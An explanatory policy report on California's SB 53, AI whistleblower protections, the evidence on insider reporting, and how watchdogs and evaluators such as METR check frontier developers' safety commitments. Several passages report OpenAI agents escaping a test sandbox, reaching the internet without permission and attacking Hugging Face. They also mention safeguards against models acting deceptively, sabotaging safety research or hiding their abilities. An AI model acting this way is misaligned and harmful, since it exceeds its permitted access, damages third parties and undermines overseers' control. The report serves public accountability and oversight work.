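Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told Winshell that AI companies had raised concerns about their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. These concerns are less serious because the law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to newspapers, and the state must consider trade secrets before passing reports on. The argument is weakest for contractors who run the same tests as employees, because the company has already trusted both with the same secrets.

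The meaning of "covered employee" is also uncertain. LawAI says the term could include a large share of a developer's staff. The whistleblower rules count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to any loss of property, so anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for addressing that risk. On the narrowest reading, the term covers only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle the question, but until then employees have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are covered. An advantage of the restriction is that people who work on these risks tend to send better-informed reports.

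Critics also object to the threshold of 50 deaths. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate whether a new kind of failure might kill 49 people or 51. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told Winshell that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The trade groups instead complained that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective for a company to know what the law covers.

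Rosenberg overstates the problem, since an employee needs only reasonable cause for their belief, not proof of how many people would die. A biologist who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen could meet that standard fairly easily. The threshold is a much greater obstacle for someone who notices an early warning sign, such as agents exchanging messages, but can't yet say where it will lead.

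SB 53 protects the employees it covers when they report a skipped test or a misleading statement before it harms anybody. Section 1102.5 protects employees outside the safety team who do the same. Winshell therefore goes too far in saying that employees have no protection until someone is hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe. Winshell reads the four kinds of critical safety incident as a list of what employees may report, but SB 53 uses that list to define which employees it covers.

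Winshell's comparison with other industries is more persuasive. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect people who report dangers that break no law, as does California's own law on health care, so this protection is not the bold new step Wiener called it. The federal laws also cover contractors.

LawAI is right that employees can now report far more than before, and this doesn't contradict the complaint about who was left out. Most of the gain comes from the duties SB 53 places on developers, because the older whistleblower law would have protected people who reported a breach of those duties even without SB 53's whistleblower section. The new section adds something valuable for perhaps a few hundred people at most companies, or many more if courts read "covered employee" broadly, while contractors gain very little.

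### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, lists no action since.

The bill would fill several of the gaps in California's law. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would cover former employees and independent contractors, and that they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Under this standard, the engineer with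 the worrying software service would have a much better case.

But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out some evaluators whom developers contract to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws. Unpaid testers would have no protection if a developer cut off their access. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to state that a company may not punish whistleblowers by taking back their shares, which can be worth far more than their salary.

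SB 53 is stricter than the federal bill in one respect, because it forbids a frontier developer even to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but wouldn't penalize a company for getting staff to sign it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such agreements discourage people who don't know that they are unenforceable. America's financial regulator can fine companies merely for imposing them, and one case in 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 attaches no fine to its ban, so a developer that breaks it risks much less than a bank that imposes such an agreement.

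In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. The amendment will protect AI workers only if both chambers approve a final text that includes it.

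Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could also weaken California's law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June, combines whistleblower protections and mandatory audits with pre-emption of certain state AI laws, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups had already told Congress that they supported Grassley's bill but that whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption".

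The details of any such trade would matter a great deal to California employees. If Congress overrode SB 53's duties but left state employment law alone, section 1102.5 would still protect anyone who reported a violation. But skipping a step in a safety framework would no longer be a violation unless federal law made it one.

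## Evidence on whether insiders come forward

Legal protection is useful only if employees come forward. There is little evidence on how often AI company staff report breaches to the authorities, since SB 53's duties took effect only in January 2026. There is better data on corporate fraud, because researchers have traced how a large number of cases came to light.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

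Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed weak cases, such as those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million. The frauds remain alleged because the companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled.

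For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud. The press sometimes called someone else the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for speaking up at Enron, but the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
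|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Others | 11% |

Employees revealed more frauds than any other group, and more than twice as many as the SEC, the federal agency that polices securities fraud. The media's share rises to almost a quarter if larger frauds count for more. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them when bets against a company had risen unusually sharply before the news broke.

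Employees come across evidence through their work, while outsiders have to search for it. Dyck and colleagues think that few, if any, frauds can happen without several employees knowing.

### The frauds that nobody reveals

A study of known frauds can't show how many stay hidden, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate this. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely, as did regulators, investors and journalists. Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that this scrutiny uncovered three times as much fraud at Andersen's former clients as at other companies.

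If Andersen's clients and other companies committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it. The share could be lower because even close scrutiny misses some frauds, or higher if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies. The estimated share caught also ranges from 29 to 52 percent depending on how misconduct is defined. On the main estimate, about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in any year.

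Combining the two studies gives a crude estimate that employees exposed about 4 percent of all frauds. They revealed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, and the estimate assumes that those 216 were a third of the total. The real figure may be higher, because some press stories probably began with a secret tip from an employee. But if several employees usually know about a fraud, most of those who know say nothing in public.

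### Payment, careers and legal protection

Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government. An employee who reveals fraud against the government can bring a qui tam action and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent of those in other industries. Three successful qui tam cases in the sample paid an average of $46.7 million.

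Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to reveal fraud, so sensitivity about public health or safety probably doesn't explain it. The gap also remained after they controlled for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. Health care had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, which suggests that the rewards did not lead to many false claims. The evidence that payment encourages employees to come forward is fairly good, but the percentages imply that only about 17 of the cases were in health care and that employees revealed seven of them.

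Coming forward hurt most of the others. More than a third of the employees hid their identity. Among those who gave their names, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. These people decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who stayed silent may have expected to lose even more.

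Congress tried to encourage employees to report fraud through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened their protection against dismissal and required listed companies to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. SB 53 includes the same two measures. After the 2002 act, the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 percent.

The fall in the employees' share doesn't show that protection discourages anyone. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many came forward. Several other rules also changed at about the same time, and the sample ends only two years later. Still, the study found no sign that protection had helped, plausibly because a law can make it risky for a company to fire someone but can't easily make managers promote them, colleagues trust them or another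 company hire them. Payment can make up for some of those losses.

Money is rarely the only motive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent had a moral motive and only 27 percent had a financial one, though only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a similar proportion feared retaliation.

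Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It therefore shows much more about why those people spoke up than about what would persuade those who stayed silent. Both studies are consistent with the view that conscience makes some people want to report, while what they expect to lose determines how many do.

### The SEC's award programme

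Since 2010, federal law has required the SEC to pay people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. By late 2024 the programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion, including $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

Payments then fell sharply. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Payments recovered somewhat later that year, and Whistleblower Network News counted more than $88 million for 25 people. An employee considering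 a report therefore can't count on an award, and may wait years for one.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Beri and Baker cite critics who consider the SEC's whistleblower programme badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 people sorting through the tips. California would receive far fewer reports because they would concern only a handful of AI developers, but someone would still have to identify the good ones.

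### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In March 2024, a government-commissioned report described serious concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). It soon emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, so people leaving the company had a strong financial reason not to voice such concerns.

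Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, he put at risk about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's wealth. AIWI also cites an online post's estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms seemed to require them to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI said that it had never tried to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the dispute.

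Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind had meanwhile published an open letter in June, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Newsio (2024) reported, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws cover illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that ban criticism
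- set up anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and others
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after internal channels fail

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. That is fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though the signatories had just explained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. The letter was more successful as an argument for changing the law. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited an open letter by OpenAI staff when they wrote to the company's chief executive the following month. The Governor's working group also cited the Right to Warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 then protected some employees who report dangers that break no law.

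Former employees have also gone directly to the authorities. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI staff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the company's restructuring plan, Fortune reported. Unlike the Right to Warn signatories, they could appeal to an existing legal obligation, OpenAI's charitable purpose, which both officials already had the power to enforce. But the plan was already public, so we can't infer from the letter whether current staff would reveal a secret safety failure.

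### Whether AI staff know and trust their channels

AIWI's *AI Companies* summarizes interviews with current and former AI company staff and contractors. These interviews are the closest available evidence on how many employees know how to report a concern, since no good survey exists. A large share of interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another said managers would automatically hear about anyone who took part in training on how to report.

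AIWI campaigns for better whistleblowing systems, so people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to it. The interviews are reasonable evidence that distrust exists at several companies, but AIWI gives no percentages, and the interviews can't show how common the distrust is. AIWI and Coventry University have started a larger anonymous survey, which was still open in mid-2026.

Employees can learn about a reporting channel more discreetly if the company publishes its policy. According to AIWI, OpenAI is the only one of six developers to have done so, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI have disclosed only that a policy exists. This may be out of date for Anthropic, since Transformer reported in December 2025 that the company was about to publish its policy. None of the six publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make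 them. xAI's safety framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it light on details.

A published whistleblowing policy may not reassure employees. Transformer notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which creates a conflict of interest. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify who could have leaked information to the press. An employee who knows this may doubt that any report made on a company system is anonymous.

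Some insiders speak to journalists instead. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies disclosed concerns anonymously through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of major models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI relied on public sources and did not check these accounts with the companies. But the cases suggest that some insiders will speak to the press even though California's whistleblower laws don't protect them for doing so.

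No report to the Attorney General under SB 53 is publicly known. Some may have been made, since the public can't request covered employees' reports and the Attorney General hasn't yet published a summary of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the case against OpenAI in November 2026, doesn't show whether any were made. Its introduction quotes current and former employees, but only their general warning that people could soon lose control of AI. It relies on OpenAI's admissions to the state for the number of incidents.

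According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An employee could have told investigators which records to ask for.

### Public protest in 2026

AI company staff protested more openly in 2026. Mission Local reported that Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February and that another Anthropic researcher publicly quit over safety risks after the Hugging Face attack. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in that attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

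Some news coverage, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the letter as a call to slow down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explains that the letter more cautiously asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in case they were needed later.

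The letter is weak evidence of whether employees would report their own employer, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who signed it were agreeing with their companies' position. Both companies endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

An official also needs specific claims to check, which a statement that AI is advancing too fast doesn't provide, however many people sign it. If an OpenAI employee had contacted the Attorney General in June 2026, a useful report would have said that agents had reached the internet without permission around May 26, named the people who knew, and identified any promise in the company's framework that this broke. An official could then have checked each point and asked OpenAI to respond.

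A resignation could lead to a specific allegation, but only if it prompts an official to call the former employee and that person is willing to answer.

### What carries over from finance

The fraud studies are most relevant when a developer has broken a specific promise. An employee who knows the company skipped a required test is in much the same position as an accountant who knows the books are false, because both can point to something that has already happened. Warnings about future harm are harder to compare with reports of fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers only after it has won sanctions, and a danger that breaks no law may never lead to sanctions.

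Delay also matters more with AI. Most of the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases was ongoing and typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it, which was often soon enough to be useful. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the warning signs in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who waited two months to report those signs would have been too late to help prevent the attack.

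Owning shares could make employees less willing to report. Dyck and colleagues checked whether large holdings of stock options gave employees more reason to expose fraud, and found that this didn't change their results. But they counted holdings as large if the average was more than $6,699 per employee, and Kokotajlo had about 300 times as much at stake. SB 53 offers no reward to offset such a loss, and a reward of 30 percent of its maximum penalty for a violation would be only $300,000.

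The number of people who know about a problem also affects the chance of a report. Suppose that each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one will come forward is 87 percent if 100 people know, but only 18 percent if ten do. A small group makes it easier for the company to guess who spoke, which may make each person less willing to report.

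Beri and Baker add that AI researchers form a close community, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job. Someone who specializes in the safety of frontier models has only a few possible employers. But three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's case studies later founded organizations, so a whistleblower whose career at one company ends may still be able to work in the field.

Moral concern about AI may outweigh some of these deterrents. But the people best placed to report a breach often have the most to lose, and California currently offers them no payment for reporting.

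## How outside groups track developers' commitments

Watchdogs compare a developer's public promises with its visible conduct, so no one inside the company has to risk a job. SB 53 strengthens this work because a large developer's framework is public, and departing from it breaks the law.

### From a promise to a verdict

A watchdog first chooses a commitment and defines what would count as breaking it. It then looks for public evidence, such as release dates and the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence shows compliance, a breach or neither.

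*OpenAI Report Card* (2026) grades OpenAI on an agreement it signed with California's Attorney General in October 2025 so that it could restructure. One term gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. Checking this requires only the new director's name, start date and any seat on the other board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, so OpenAI kept this promise.

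According to the report card, OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirements but not its intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. An official can't penalize a company for doing only what it agreed to do, though this may be a fair criticism of the agreement itself.

Most safety commitments are harder to check because developers revise their policies, and a watchdog has to find the version that applied on the relevant day. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so the text on its website may be up to a month out of date. A watchdog relying on that text could accuse the company of breaking a promise it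 had already withdrawn.

Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. If a system card doesn't mention a safeguard, the developer may not have used it, or may have used it without describing it. The omission is a breach in itself only if the developer had to publish the information. Otherwise, the watchdog can ask the developer about the safeguard but can't conclude from the omission alone that the developer broke a commitment.

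Promises about internal use may be impossible to check from outside. If a developer promises to test each model before most of its staff can use it, a watchdog would need to know when staff got access, and companies rarely announce that date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that evaluators from METR learned these dates for Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company let them in.

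### What the ratings measure

The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the domains. The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
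|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- |

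Some grade changes mean less than they seem to. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and may have changed very little since the winter. xAI fell further, from fourth place to seventh. In existential safety, a domain not shown in the table, no company scored above a D+.

The grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A developer that made only a few modest promises and kept them would comply with SB 53 but still get a poor grade, and a developer with an ambitious framework could come first in the index while breaking the law. The index also covers matters outside SB 53, such as military use of AI, which Future of Life Institute's reviewers flagged as an emerging risk.

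The reviewers can also object to conduct that the law allows. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, so weakening a promise isn't a breach. The public will notice a weakened promise only if someone compares the old text with the new one.

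Axios published its article on July 7, the same day that OpenAI started the test run in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment at the time because it ran a broad set of tests and used several outside testers. Reviewers could reasonably credit it for that, but they were grading which tests OpenAI ran and disclosed, and had little way of knowing whether its sandbox would contain the agents.

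Academic researchers have scored the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks. The criteria cover how each company commits to identifying, analysing and reducing risks and assigning responsibility for them, and they come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

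Both exercises ranked Anthropic first and found the field as a whole weak, but they disagree about how weak. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, while the other exercise's 34 percent would be a failing mark in most exams. Much of this gap probably comes from comparing AI companies, which have had a few years to develop their rules, with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades. The exercises also assessed companies at different times, December 2025 and July 2026.

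The agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because both groups of reviewers relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. Ten of the institute's 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other domain. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in both reviews, whether or not it behaves better in private.

An official deciding whether to escalate cannot identify a breach from either score, but the framework scores may help show where a breach would be hard to establish. If a framework scores 8 percent because it omits most matters or describes them vaguely, it contains little that a company could clearly violate.

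### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) covered the first allegation on February 10, 2026, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before.

The disputed commitment, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was to apply special safeguards to models with high cybersecurity risk. These would protect against misaligned behaviour, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project compared the commitment and Altman's statement with what OpenAI had published about the model, and concluded that the company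 didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI's system card for the model describes some safety training, for example to stop it from destroying data, so readers have to judge which measures would count as the promised safeguards. But OpenAI defended itself by saying that the safeguards weren't required, not by pointing to such measures.

OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

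The choice between these readings also determines who can check the promise. If high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger the safeguards, an outsider needs to know only how OpenAI classified the model, which OpenAI had announced, and whether the safeguards were in place. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, whether the safeguards were required depends on a judgment that OpenAI made in private.

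OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but coming first on a benchmark doesn't show that a model has passed a particular threshold. Neither side could prove its case with public evidence.

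The Midas Project's better argument was that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Instead, OpenAI explained both the rule and why it didn't apply in the same document. A court might see this explanation as a change to the framework, in which case OpenAI would have had to publish the modified text with a justification within 30 days. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and it's unclear whether a judge would treat it like one.

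It is also unclear which document bound OpenAI in February. The company now names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but it didn't publish that document until May. If it had argued that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary, it would have had to identify another framework it was following at the time. Instead, it said it was confident in its compliance.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety. It couldn't confirm or deny that any investigation existed, so the Midas Project had no way to know whether anyone had looked at its evidence.

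### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework itself, in which OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will place the model in one of three risk tiers in each category, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

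Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on September 14 that the Midas Project had looked for these tiers and found none. OpenAI had made three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Each release should have had a tier for each of the four categories, or 12 tiers in total. None of the system cards mentioned a tier or had a section that matched any of the categories. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

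This promise was much easier to test than the one in February. It applied to every new model, so no one first had to decide whether a model was dangerous enough for the promise to apply. Anyone could check it by searching three documents for the word "tier", without knowing how to measure autonomy.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published evaluations of the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the foundation of its approach. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two frameworks similarly in May, when it said the newer one covers both California's law and the EU's code of practice.

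This answer is most convincing for cyber offence. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which is for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. It had clearly assessed that risk and hadn't tried to play it down, so it may simply have failed to translate one scale into the other. But the tier is supposed to determine the safeguards, and a reader can't tell which tier "critical" corresponds to.

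The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, as The Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk to translate. OpenAI could argue that test results published under other headings amount to an assessment, but it had treated loss of control as a separate category in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI promised to assess models and assign tiers, and it might say that it did this privately. It would then probably have broken a different requirement, because SB 53 makes large developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report for each new model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have summarized the result, and if it made no assessment, it departed from its framework. OpenAI has a better excuse for leaving out harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the dangers in SB 53's definition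 of catastrophic risk.

The published evidence therefore supports the September allegation more strongly than the February one. In its reply, OpenAI treats the Frontier Governance Framework as a description of what it already does under another policy, but SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework.

It is not publicly known whether Attorney General Bonta investigated the September allegation. His November lawsuit against OpenAI was over the Hugging Face attack.

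The disputes show how the wording of a developer's promises affects enforcement. The Midas Project could identify an omission when the promise was clear, such as a tier for every model, but outsiders could not test OpenAI's defence when the promise was conditional. SB 53 lets developers write either kind, and a company that watched both disputes might conclude that conditional promises are safer.

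### What evaluators see from inside

The Midas Project couldn't read what OpenAI's internal experts had concluded about autonomy. Evaluators invited by a developer can sometimes read such records. METR has done so at Anthropic, which publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of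 the model, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

The next report, in August, contained a claim that outsiders could not check. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably but put the gain at less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall gain might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

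The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

This falls well short of an accusation that Anthropic lied, because the central estimate was just below two. But readers of the public report couldn't have known how close to two it was or that Anthropic itself had doubts, even if they had compared the report with other public documents.

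METR published its own estimate on the same day. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

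### Redactions and consent

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR could state its main conclusions, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts.

Readers can examine the part of the argument based on benchmark scores, but it leaves a lot of room for doubt. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR's judgment that the true ratio is around two also drew on evidence that the public can't see, so readers can't fully check that judgment.

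Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could make the race between companies more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic decided what to remove. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

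Besides its power to redact, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. This was the only part of the work that would have compared the company's priorities with its spending. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

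The terms had nevertheless improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, though it made no redactions. For the November documents, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

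In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted to see more, but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get a report. Mowshowitz also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, and the company wouldn't get to choose which requests to answer.

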